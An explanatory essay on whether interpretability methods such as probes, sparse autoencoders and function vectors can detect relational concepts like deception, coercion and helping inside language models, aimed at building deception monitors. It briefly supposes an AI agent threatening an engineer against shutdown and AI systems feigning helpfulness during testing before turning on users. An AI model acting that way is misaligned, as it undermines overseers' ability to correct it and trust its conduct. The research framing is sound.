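# Can interpretability find relational and event concepts inside AI models?

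## Objects, relations and events, and how researchers look for them in a model

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers often pick a concept, such as a particular bridge or city, and look for the internal activity that corresponds to it. This search often succeeds for concepts of things. It is less clear what it can find for a sentence like "the model plans to deceive the user", or for a second sentence that swaps "model" and "user". Both sentences contain a model, a user, a plan and a deception. A developer should not release an AI system that fits the first sentence, whereas public chatbots routinely encounter users who fit the second. A bag of concepts, meaning a readout that lists which concepts are active but not how they are related, would be the same for both sentences.

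The terms for describing the difference come mostly from linguistics and psychology. An object concept is a concept of a thing or kind that can apply to one item alone: a tulip is a tulip whatever else is in the room. A relational concept applies only to two or more items that stand in a certain relation, as "capital of" applies to Paris and France together. An event concept is a concept of something that happens, with participants in different roles, such as treating or threatening. A role is a place in a relation (deceiver, deceived), and a filler is the entity that occupies it. Linguists call the participant who performs an action the agent and the participant who undergoes it the patient, so the user is the patient in the first sentence above and the agent in the second. (This is a different use of the word from "AI agent", a system that carries out tasks on its own.)

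Two sentences with the same concepts and opposite role assignments form a role-swapped pair. They differ in binding, the representation of what fills each role. Researchers also use "binding" for the representation of which attribute belongs to which entity, as in "a tall doctor and a short nurse". Deception, coercion and helping are relations between one party and another, so detecting them inside a model requires finding the binding as well as the concept.

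### Relational concepts in psychology

Psychologists separated relational concepts from object concepts long before anyone looked for either in a language model. One starting point was that children's first words are mostly nouns. Gentner (1982), in *Why Nouns Are Learned before Verbs*, argued that nouns are easier to learn because they name objects, which are cohesive bundles of perceptions that a child encounters as separate things. Verbs and prepositions express only some of the relations in a scene, and languages differ in which ones, so a child has to learn these words as a system. For example, English motion verbs tend to express the manner of a movement, Spanish verbs its path, and verbs in Atsugewi, a language of northern California, the shape of the thing that moves. Gentner (2006), in *Why Verbs Are Hard to Learn*, takes this standard example from the linguist Leonard Talmy. Other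 researchers disputed the early lead of nouns with evidence from Korean and Mandarin, though Gentner (2016), in *Language as cognitive tool kit*, reports that later studies across languages have largely supported it.

Gentner limited the claim to concrete nouns because many nouns are themselves relational. In *Relational Categories*, Gentner and Kurtz (2004) contrast categories like tulips and camels, whose members share many properties, with categories like barriers, gifts and enemies, whose members may share only a relation. On their account even "bridge" is relational, since a bridge has to connect two things and can connect generations as well as river banks, though a particular bridge is still an object. They write an event as a schema with places to fill, such as robbery(thief, goods, victim). In their study, people given four minutes to list examples produced about 23 for categories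 like "fruit" and about 14 for categories like "trap". They regard the distinction as a continuum, so on their view a sharp split inside a language model would be surprising.

Much of this may not carry over to AI. Gentner's argument from perception does not obviously apply to a model that learns only from text, because the model receives nouns and verbs in the same form. The point about sparse shared structure does carry over, and so does Gentner and Kurtz's warning that "thematic groupings" are not relational categories. Popcorn, a ticket and a date, for example, all go with a trip to the cinema but play different roles in it. Similarly, a pattern inside a model that appears whenever a text is about deception might represent the relation, or it could equally be a thematic grouping that includes liars, victims, disguises and fraud trials.

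### Inside a language model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Each layer adds to the activation it receives, so the activation at any layer equals the token's starting numbers plus everything the layers so far have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). This running total is called the residual stream.

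Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) make the additions. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, while MLPs work on each position separately and seem to do much of the recall of facts. Attention heads are especially relevant to role-swapped pairs. Most chatbots process text from left to right, so in "the user plans to deceive the model" the activation at "user" cannot depend on "deceive", which comes later. If the model represents the user as the deceiver, it has to do so at a later token, using information that attention heads have carried there.

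An activation in a large model has thousands of numbers, and it would be convenient if each had a meaning of its own. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review evidence against this: single neurons respond to several unrelated things, and so do single attention heads. The usual unit is now the feature, a direction in activation space that stands for one concept and can be active to a greater or lesser degree. On this picture an activation *h* is approximately a sum,

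*h* ≈ *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + *a*₃*f*₃ + …

where each *f* is a feature's direction and each *a* is its strength on the current input. Barez and colleagues treat the picture as a useful approximation with known exceptions, and they use "feature" more widely, for curved shapes in activation space as well as straight directions.

The directions for "model", "deceives" and "user" add up to the same total whether the model deceives the user or the user deceives the model, because a sum doesn't depend on order. The formula can therefore represent the two cases differently only if some of the features already contain the role, or if the features differ from one token to the next.

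### The tools

Sharkey and colleagues describe two ways to study a network. A researcher can start with a concept and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it, or divide the network into parts first and then work out what each part does.

The linear probe is the main tool for researchers who start with a concept and look for it in a model. The researcher collects sentences, labels them (1 if the model is the deceiver, 0 if it is not), records the model's activations on each sentence, and fits the weighted sum of the activation values that best predicts the label. The weights *w* define a direction in activation space, and the probe's score for a new activation *h* is *w·h* plus a constant.

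A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features in a model without using labels. It is a separate network that learns to reconstruct the model's activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary, with one penalty for reconstruction errors and another for using many features at once. A person or, often, another language model then names each feature after reading the texts on which it is most active. A name like "deception" can fit all of those texts without specifying who deceives whom.

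Probes and SAEs only read activations. With other tools, researchers change an activation partway through the computation and record how the output changes. Steering adds a multiple of a direction *v* to the activation *h*, giving *h* + *αv*. To steer refusal, researchers take the average activation on requests that a model refuses, subtract the average on requests that it answers, and add the difference to push the model towards refusing. Ablation removes part of the activation. For a probe direction *w*, this means subtracting the component along *w*, which leaves *h* − (*h·w* / *w·w*) *w*.

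Patching, which replaces an activation with one from another input, is well suited to role-swapped sentence pairs. A researcher can give a model the first sentence with the question "who is the target of the deception?", replace the activation at one token and layer with the one from the second sentence, and see whether the answer changes from "the user" to "the model".

### What it means to find a concept

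When researchers claim to have found a concept in a model, they may mean that they can decode it, that it is located in one identifiable part of the model, or that the model uses it. These claims are easy to confuse, but each requires different evidence.

A concept is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations. Decodability is weak evidence of where the concept is in the model. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a probe on Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text. The probe could use all 4,096 numbers in the activation, and it succeeded at every layer. Its results did not single out layer 5, where interventions had their largest effect.

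Being able to decode a property from a model also doesn't show that the model uses it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained very small transformers, with two layers and one attention head each, to continue strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). The right closing bracket is the one that matches the most recent unclosed opening bracket. Probes could decode the depth of nesting, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. But ablating the depth direction on those versions did not reduce accuracy on distant bracket pairs. Blocking the attention head from attending to the matching opening bracket reduced accuracy by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a randomly chosen link.

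The model may still use depth information. Further tests inside the attention head suggested that the decodable directions help determine where the head attends. Barez and colleagues note that, in general, a model may hold redundant copies of the same information, so a null result from ablation does not prove that the information is unused.

The same gap appears in a full-sized language model, though it is smaller. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) took a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer factual questions deceptively, and broke the probe's direction down into SAE features. Only about 12% of the features that weighed most in the probe were also among those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Ablating these shared features flipped up to 27% of the model's True/False answers, compared with about 6% for features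 important only to the probe and 1% for random features. Across five repetitions with smaller shared groups, the shared figure averaged 10.5%, so the probe-only features had a little over half the effect of the shared ones.

Whether a model uses the information that can be decoded from it matters more for some purposes than for others. Barez and colleagues accept that an alarm may only need the information to be decodable. Explaining what a model does, or repairing it, requires knowing what information the model uses.

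### Why probes need controls

A probe has thousands of adjustable weights, so it can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the concept. The most common reason is that it learns which words go with which label. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) raises this problem for grammar, where a probe for grammatical category may be detecting which word is present. The risk is greater for roles, because nouns suggest them even outside a sentence. *Syntax and Semantics Meet in the "Middle"* (2023) gives "John" as a likely agent and "vase" as a likely patient.

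One way to check whether a probe has just memorised words is to train a second probe on arbitrary labels. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) use this standard check in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They give every word an arbitrary label, so the second probe can do well only by memorising words. Researchers call the difference between the real probe's score and the second probe's score selectivity. If the real probe scores 90% and the second scores 85%, the real probe has mostly memorised which label goes with each word.

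Another check is to test the probe on held-out words, which never occurred in its training data. In *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) examined classifiers that took two words and judged whether one implied the other, as "cat" implies "animal". The classifiers had learned which words, such as "animal", are typical in the second place and largely ignored the first word, so they weren't detecting the relation between the two. A deception probe could go wrong in the same way.

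Ablation needs its own control, since removing almost anything may damage a model. The standard control is to remove a random subspace, made up of as many randomly chosen directions as the ablation targets. Oddly, in the bracket experiment, removing a few random directions did substantial harm, while removing the same number of directions that encoded distance between brackets did almost none.

Role-swapped pairs are a strict control. A probe that responds only to which concepts are present gives the same answer to both sentences, so it gets one of each pair wrong and scores exactly 50%. A probe could still pass by detecting which noun comes first, but adding passive sentences like "the user was deceived by the model" rules this out.

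Researchers hold three main views of what a careful search of this kind should find. The first is that relations and actions are features like any others, so "deceives", or even "the model deceives the user", would have its own direction. The second is that a relation is a map from one representation to another, so "capital of" would take the representation of France to that of Paris. The third is that models bind fillers to roles, for instance by tensor products, which multiply a vector for the role by a vector for its filler.

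## What deception, coercion and helping consist of

Deception, coercion and helping are more complicated relations than "capital of", because each depends on what one party believes or wants regarding the other. Philosophers have argued for decades about the exact conditions for each. Their arguments are useful here because they often rely on pairs of cases that look almost the same but differ in one part.

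### Deception

On the traditional definition, given in *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The parts are a speaker, a target, a proposition, the speaker's belief that the proposition is false, and the speaker's intention that the target believe it anyway. ("Speaker" is a loose word, since people also deceive by packing a suitcase or wearing a police uniform.)

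Deceiving is different from lying. A lie is traditionally a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to someone with the intention that they believe it. It does not have to succeed, or even be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is untrue, but the comrade is in fact there, so the prisoner has lied without deceiving anyone about where his comrade is. A speaker can also deceive without lying. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him last night. If John concludes that she hasn't seen him, she has deceived him with a true statement. A detector that looked only for statements the speaker believes to be false would flag the prisoner's statement but miss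 Mary's deception.

Philosophers dispute almost every part of the definition of deception. Thomas Carson holds that a speaker can deceive without believing the claim is false, as long as they don't believe it is true. On this view, a speaker who has no idea whether a bridge is safe deceives someone by convincing them it is safe when it is dangerous. This matters for language models, which can write confidently on subjects where it is unclear whether they have any belief. Other philosophers require the deceiver to work through evidence, so giving someone a false belief by operating on their brain would not count. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan define deception much more broadly, including keeping someone from learning a truth, silently letting someone keep a false belief, and even misleading someone by accident.

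Many philosophers don't count that last case as deception, and a deception detector for AI would have to exclude it too, because otherwise every honest mistake would count as deception. Suppose Steffi wrongly thinks there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so. If she had set out to fool him, Paul would have ended up with the same false belief and her words could have been the same, but her beliefs and intentions would have been different.

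Correcting an error is another harmless case, and chatbots do it often. As in deception, the speaker doesn't believe the proposition, the target does, and the speaker has an intention about the target's belief. But a speaker who is correcting an error wants the target to give the belief up. A bag of concepts that included "false belief", "user" and "intention" would fit both cases.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a formal definition that Ward and other colleagues developed for AI systems. It refers only to behaviour. The setting is a structural causal game, which is a diagram of how chance events, agents' decisions and agents' payoffs influence one another. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it is false. Roughly,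 an agent intends to cause an outcome if it would be content to switch to some alternative policy were the outcome guaranteed anyway. Agent S then deceives agent T about a proposition φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

Their first example is a war game between S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T sees this and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if S is weak. S gets 2 points if T doesn't attack, plus 1 point for the action that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). In equilibrium S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S gets 2 points by defending, compared with 1 point for retreating and being attacked. When S is weak, T has a false belief, since it acts as though S is strong and would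 have attacked if it had observed that S was weak. S also intends to cause T's decision, since a weak S would retreat and get 3 points if T were certain not to attack.

This definition requires S to intend T's decision, whereas the traditional one requires S to intend T's belief. So it also covers a salesperson who knows that a buyer wrongly thinks a car was built in Japan, and who closes the sale on price without correcting the mistake, if the buyer would have refused the car on learning the truth. Chisholm and Feehan would accept this as deception by omission, but the salesperson did not cause the false belief. The behavioural test for belief also differs from what interpretability researchers look for. S defends whether it is strong or weak, so by that test it believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak, although it has observed which is true. A probe might well find this information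 in S's activations.

The same experiments illustrate how much deception has in common with honest communication. One way to prevent deception was to cut the link between S's action and T's decision during training, which worked in the war game. In a second game, T had to guess a number that only S could see, and S could score only by influencing T. With the link cut, S learned nothing, because the method removed honest reports along with false ones. Another method checked S's policy against the full definition of deception and rejected it if it matched. This left S with the best honest policy in both games.

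That check covered every possible state of a tiny game, and nobody can do the same for a language model. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that labelling even one example as strategic deception requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals, and that for current models these claims may not be clearly true or false. They borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its body and cannot stop. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden, may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks.

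A model that developers have fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog. One way to test this is to vary what the target believes. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it is probably not tracking the owner's beliefs. "Deception" therefore covers quite different behaviours. This may partly explain why probes trained on one type of lie tend to transfer poorly to others, a pattern noted in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026).

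### Coercion

Most recent work on coercion starts from a 1969 paper by Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his conditions. P coerces Q into not doing A if P aims to keep Q from doing A; P tells Q that if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less attractive to Q than not doing it; Q finds this credible; and Q doesn't do A, partly to make the consequence less likely.

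Nozick and most other theorists count an act as coercion only if the target gives in. Kiener reports in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that others treat coercion as a technique that the coercer uses whether or not the target gives in. The second definition suits monitoring AI systems better, since a developer would want to know about failed threats too.

The harder problem is to distinguish threats from offers, because both say that P will do something if and only if Q does something. "Your money or your life" is a threat from a robber, but a pharmaceutical company could mean it as an offer of a life-saving drug. The difference depends on the baseline, which is the situation the target would be in without the proposal. Refusing the robber leaves the target worse off than the baseline, while refusing the company leaves them just as ill as before.

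"Normal" can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen, though. Nozick imagines an owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does A. This is an offer against the first baseline but a threat against the second. Nozick uses whichever baseline the target prefers. Michael Gorr would base the baseline on the target's preferences in all cases, but this seems to go too far, because customers would prefer free electricity and so cutting off people who don't pay would count as coercion.

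Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987), which the Stanford entry treats as the current standard, sets two tests for whether P coerces Q. P must propose to make Q worse off than Q morally ought to be, and Q must have no reasonable choice but to give in. The second test depends on what P demands. Someone threatened with a beating may have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but could still reasonably refuse to commit a murder.

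Wertheimer's account has trouble with legitimate threats. Kiener notes that critics of moral baselines think a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is coercing someone, however justified the threat. Joel Feinberg instead defined coercion by how much pressure the target feels, and Scott Anderson by the coercer's use of greater power. If Wertheimer is right, a detector could find the threat, the demand and the fear without finding coercion, because coercion also depends on what the target is entitled to. A more realistic detector would look for threats and leave a person to judge what the target is entitled to.

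A warning is the closest harmless counterpart of a threat. Anderson's *On the Immorality of Threatening* gives an example in which L learns that N plans to beat up M if M does a certain thing, and tells M. This puts as much pressure on M as a threat would, but L is reporting a danger that exists anyway, whereas a threat creates the danger or seems to. L may even be doing M a great favour.

The wording of a statement may not show whether it is a threat or a warning. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on Nozick's paper, gives the example "One more step, and you are dead!", which could come from a gunman or from a passer-by who has seen a loose rock overhead. Suppose an AI agent tells an engineer, "If you shut me down now, the records will be lost." This is a warning if the shutdown itself would destroy the records and a threat if the agent would delete them.

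Knowing who would cause the harm isn't always enough to distinguish a threat from a warning. The handout also describes Nozick's case of an employer who announces that the factory will close if the workers vote for a union. The announcement is a warning if the employer would prefer to close in that event and says so purely to inform the workers. The same words are a threat if the employer would rather stay open but commits to closing in order to sway the vote. Philosophers disagree about an employer who really would close but makes the same announcement to deter the workers.

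### Helping

Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, built a mathematical model of how people recognise helping. The idea is that a helper's goal contains the other agent's goal. If agent *i* wants something, such as to reach a flower, and agent *j* may be helping, then *j*'s reward in state *S* is

*R*ⱼ(*S*, *A*ⱼ) = *ρ* · E[*R*ᵢ(*S*, *A*ᵢ)] − *c*(*S*, *A*ⱼ)

where E[*R*ᵢ] is the reward that *j* expects *i* to get, *c* is the cost to *j* of its own action *A*ⱼ, and *ρ* is how much *j* cares about *i*'s reward. A helper has a positive *ρ* and a hinderer a negative one. Nothing in the formula specifies a movement, so pushing someone along, clearing their path and stepping aside can all be helping. An accidental benefit corresponds to *ρ* = 0. An agent that shoves a boulder out of its own way may open a path for someone else, but it would have done so whatever the other agent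 wanted.

Twenty adults watched short videos of a large and a small agent moving around a maze, and judged whether the large one wanted to reach a flower, reach a tree, help the small one or hinder it. The researchers compared these judgments with two computer models. One used the formula above to infer the goals that would best explain the agents' movements. The other used ten surface cues, such as the distance between the agents and how it had just changed.

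For goals that involved only an object, the cue-based model's correlations with human judgments were 0.85 for the flower and 0.90 for the tree, slightly better than the goal-based model's. It could also identify a goal as social, but it was poor at distinguishing helping from hindering, with a correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.73 for the goal-based model. In many cases where people were confident that they saw helping, or that they saw hindering, the cue-based model gave the two roughly equal probabilities.

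This is evidence about how people judge moving shapes, and it may not carry over to language models. But we would expect this result if helping and hindering share most of their surface features and differ in how one agent's goal relates to the other's. The goal-based model has gaps too. Ullman and colleagues note that its helpers act only if the other agent has some chance of success, whereas people often help with goals they think are very unlikely to be achieved. Also, an agent that helps only to gain trust could behave exactly like a real helper for a long time. Smith and colleagues mention this risk for AI systems, which could feign helpfulness during testing and turn against their users after release.

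### What a detector would have to recover

The table sets each concept beside the harmless cases that resemble it most.

| Concept | Parts | Harmless counterpart | What tells them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Speaker, target, false proposition, speaker's disbelief, intention that the target believe it | Honest mistake | The mistaken speaker believes the proposition too |
| | | Correcting an error | The speaker wants the target to give up the false belief |
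| Coercion | Coercer, target, demand, threatened consequence, baseline, lack of a reasonable alternative | Warning | The danger does not come from the speaker |
| | | Offer | Refusing leaves the target no worse off than the baseline |
| Helping | Helper, recipient, recipient's goal, helper's aim of advancing it | Accidental benefit | The agent would have done the same whatever the recipient wanted |

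Reversing the roles gives one more counterpart for every row, such as a user who threatens a model.

A detector would therefore have to recover the type of act, who fills each role, and what each party believes and intends. It could recover one of these without the others. In "the broker deceived the client", the verb gives the type of act and the grammar gives the roles, so a model could represent both without working out what the broker believed. The cue-based model in the maze experiment did not have to work out the roles, because only the large agent could help or hinder, but it still often could not tell whether that agent was helping or hindering.

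Recognizing deception in a model's own conduct is a different problem from recognizing it in a sentence about a broker. No verb labels the act, so whether it counts as deception depends on the model's beliefs and intentions. The roles may be easier to identify, since for a monitor that reads only the model's replies to a user, the context may already show who would be deceiving whom.

Each requirement also needs its own test. A role-swapped pair tests whether a detector can identify who is deceiving whom, but not whether it can distinguish a lie from an honest mistake, because the speaker, target and words can be the same in both. A set of lies and honest mistakes does test this, but if the model is always the speaker, a detector could pass without representing who the deceiver is.

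## The view that relations and actions are features like any others

On the simplest view, a model needs no special mechanism to represent relations. The probes and SAEs that find object concepts would also find relational ones, and building a deception detector would mostly mean choosing the right feature.

### The linear representation hypothesis

This view rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which is roughly the claim that neural networks represent concepts as directions. Its formula is the sum of features given earlier, which Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, simplify to one vector *c* for each concept in the text:

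*h* = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ

The best-known evidence is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge constantly and identified itself as the bridge.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version already has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version is very hard to refute, because finding a feature that isn't a direction doesn't contradict it. The survey proposes limiting each claim to one model, one location in it, one concept and one dataset. So finding a direction for "announces" in one model is little evidence that "deceives" has one in another.

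Some evidence in the survey supports this view for relations. Researchers trained linear probes on a small transformer that had learned the board game Othello from game records. Probes for whether a piece was black or white were right only 62–75% of the time, but probes for whether it was "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. "Mine" is a relation between a piece and a player, so the relational concept was easier to read here.

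*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) defends the hypothesis, but one of its examples is less encouraging. It lists properties that a representation of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title" should make available: the headline is about tennis, mentions Djokovic, mentions Nadal, and describes a championship match, an event in England and a decisive victory. All of these would still be true if Nadal had won. The paper doesn't present the list as complete, but for this view to work, the full list would have to include something like "Djokovic wins".

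### Features for actions and relations

Researchers have found units that respond to particular kinds of action. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied small transformers trained to have nearly all their weights at zero, which makes the remaining weights easier to examine. In a model trained on simple stories, one neuron detects verbs of speech, judging by its activity. It is most active on verbs such as "announced", "whispered" and "urged", and its most negative values are mainly on "is" and "are".

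The neuron's weights add some detail to that label. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 input weights with the largest effects. They set each weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then tested the rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. Six of the weights raise the neuron's activity on speech verbs. Three lower it on words like "thought" and "believed", one lowers it on "would" and "could", seven respond to commas and full stops, and three respond to narrower patterns, such as the word "as". So the neuron separates saying from thinking, partly by using nearby punctuation. Not all the rules were reliable. The one for "would" and "could" recovered only 27% of its weight's effect.

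This description doesn't include who is speaking. Across all the models in the study, the rules rarely depended on more than two or three neighbouring words, and none resembled "this word is the subject of the sentence". But the method could have missed a role like that, because the rules were short programs that checked nearby words.

An SAE feature for bodily verbs comes closer to including a participant. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, used a 2023 SAE for a one-layer model to examine the word "growing" in the *Moby-Dick* phrase "growing grim about the mouth". Four features were noticeably active: one for forms of "grow", one for words ending in "-ing", one for first-person words and the passage of time, and one for physical or bodily verbs. The last is also active on "his knees flexed" and "her nostrils flared", so Grindrod suggests that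 it responds to verbs that have a body part as a participant. This would be a feature for a kind of event together with a kind of filler. However, Grindrod picked this example because it was unusually clean. Most words activate more features, some of which are hard to interpret as part of the word's meaning.

*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) gives similar evidence for relations in factual knowledge. It describes neurons that matter for a particular relation, regardless of the entity. Switching off more of these neurons made a model fail on more facts involving that relation. Different relations could share neurons, and switching off those for one relation sometimes improved the model's answers about another.

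### Function vectors

In 2023 two research groups found that a single vector could make a model apply a relation. A model given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" will usually continue with "small", following the antonym pattern in the examples. The researchers extracted a vector from the model's activations on such prompts, in one version by averaging the outputs of a few attention heads. When they added this vector to the activations on a new prompt without examples, the model gave the antonym of the word in that prompt. The same method worked for "capital of". These vectors became known as function vectors or task vectors.

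Later work has confirmed that the vectors are effective but found them hard to read. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compares them with the logit lens, a method that treats an activation from the middle of a model as if it came from the last layer and lists the words it makes most likely. In one Mistral model, function vectors for antonyms succeeded 88% of the time, while the logit lens scored 18%. The gap was smaller in a Gemma 2 model, at 96% and 77%. This is the reverse of the bracket experiment described earlier, in which probes could decode information that the model did not seem to need.

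Function vectors also contain information about the prompt's language and format, not just the relation. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports that vectors extracted from French prompts pushed models towards French antonyms, and that vectors from multiple-choice prompts made models more likely to output an opening bracket. Vectors from Spanish prompts favoured French answers when French was the alternative, which suggests a general signal for "foreign language". A different kind of vector, which the paper calls a concept vector, steered models more consistently across formats.

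A function vector can select a relation, but it does not have to represent which entity fills which role, because the prompt supplies one entity and the model's answer is the other.

### Comparing things and relations in one model

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, made the most direct comparison of the two kinds of concept. In a question about the capital of China, they call China the concept and "capital of" the relation, and they looked for the parts of the model that correspond to each. Their main model was Gemma 2 2B, for which SAEs were already available at every layer. A typical prompt gave three examples of countries and their capitals and ended with "The capital city of China is". They isolated the parts as follows:

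1. At each layer, they kept the features that were among the five most active at any token of the prompt.
2. They linked a feature to one in the next layer if the two rose and fell together across the prompt (a correlation above 0.9).
3. They dropped features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text, since these are too general to interpret.
4. They treated each connected group of remaining features as a component, set its features to zero, and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

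Usually only two or three components per prompt had a large effect, and the researchers decided by hand which ones represented the concept and the relation. The automatic descriptions of the features were a poor guide, as none of the components for Spain had a description that mentioned Spain. But the components were fairly stable. The one for China was identical whether the prompt asked about the capital or the currency.

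The model normally gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Ablating the China component changed its top answers to Madrid, Warsaw and Rome, which are also capitals. Ablating the capital component instead spread the probability thinly over words like "the", "China", "Beijing" and "Shanghai".

The researchers then ablated one component and amplified another on new questions with different wording. They amplified a component by raising each of its features by a proportion of that feature's highest recorded activation. When they replaced the China component with the Nigeria component in a question about China's language, the model answered "English". When they replaced the language component with the capital component, it answered "Beijing". When they replaced both components in a question about China's currency, the model answered as if the question were about Nigeria's language. The table gives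 the success rates for all three sets of questions.

| Questions | Replacing the concept | Replacing the relation | Replacing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, currency and language of 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation of 11 words into three languages | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Five transformations of 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

With verbs, replacing the concept worked least often for capitalisation (18%), because the model usually gave the new verb without a capital letter. Replacing the relation failed mainly for "synonym of", "antonym of" and "past tense of". Steering towards these three never worked when the verb stayed the same, and almost never when the verb changed too. Deng and colleagues point out that the successful components seem to promote a kind of answer, such as a city or a French word, and that the antonyms of different words don't form a kind in this way. They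 suggest that attention heads may handle these relations instead, which would fit the finding that function vectors work for antonyms.

Neither kind of concept was represented by a single feature. Manipulating only the most influential feature reduced the success rates on the country questions to 83% for concepts, 83% for relations and 75% for both together. This is a problem for monitoring that relies on one feature, but not for the broader idea that relations and objects are represented in the same way.

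The two kinds did differ in where they were in the network. Eight of the ten country components began in the first layer, as did all the components for words and verbs. Most relation components occupied only the last quarter to half of the network. Country components can start early because the token "China" almost identifies the country before the model has combined it with anything else. Deng and colleagues suggest that relations come later because they are more abstract. However, the researchers selected components for their effect on the answer, and a component that makes the model name a city may have to act near the output. The late position of relation components is therefore only weak evidence that relations are more abstract.

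The study also could not test binding. Each question mentions only one country, so "China" and "capital" can go together in only one way, and an unordered set of concepts is enough to get the answer. But an unordered set containing "model", "user" and "deceives" doesn't show whether the model deceives the user or the user deceives the model.

Video might be a good place to look for action features, since opening a door and closing it can involve the same frames in opposite orders. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) found that standard SAE features switched on and off from frame to frame, which reduced a measure of their stability over time by 36%. Training the SAE with an extra objective for consistency across space and time fixed this, and classifying actions from the resulting features was 3.9 percentage points more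 accurate than classifying them from the raw activations. Standard SAEs may therefore miss some of what distinguishes actions in video. But this doesn't show that actions are harder to find than objects, and a classifier can recognise pushing without identifying who pushes whom.

### How many features this would take

The main objection to this view is that it seems to need too many features. Suppose a model represents 10,000 entities and 1,000 verbs that take an agent and a patient. If every proposition, such as "the linguist deceives the chef", has its own feature, the model needs 10,000 × 1,000 × 10,000 features, or 100 billion.

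A scheme that needs fewer features has one for each pair of an entity and a role, such as "user as agent". Zhang and McCoy think that even a feature for every pairing of a word with a grammatical slot would require a "hopelessly large" number. That may be true for all of grammar, but two roles would need only 20,000 features, plus 1,000 for the verbs. The features "model as agent", "deceives" and "user as patient" would be enough to distinguish "the model deceives the user" from "the user deceives the model", but such features become ambiguous when a sentence describes two events. Features for roles in particular verbs, such as "user as deceiver", would number 20 million. That many may be possible, since Grindrod notes that researchers have trained SAEs with up to 34 million features.

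Surprisingly, a model might have room even for 100 billion. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that a layer can store *m* features, and let linear probes read them all, with a number of dimensions on the order of

*k*² log *m*

where *k* is the largest number of features active at once. Their construction gives each feature a random direction, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. Each active feature then disturbs the probe for any other feature only slightly. If each disturbance is smaller than *ε*/*k*, then *k* of them add up to less than *ε*. Because the number of features appears only inside a logarithm, going from 21,000 features to 100 billion requires only about two and a half times as many dimensions for the same *k*. It might even require fewer, since a whole proposition needs one active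 feature per event instead of three.

Learning the features is a more serious problem than storing them. A model could learn a separate feature for "the linguist deceives the chef" only from texts in which that happens, and most of the 100 billion combinations would never occur in its training data. Yet language models handle new combinations all the time. A model could instead use a general rule to construct the direction for a new proposition from its parts, but this would be a form of binding and would abandon the view that propositions are features like any others.

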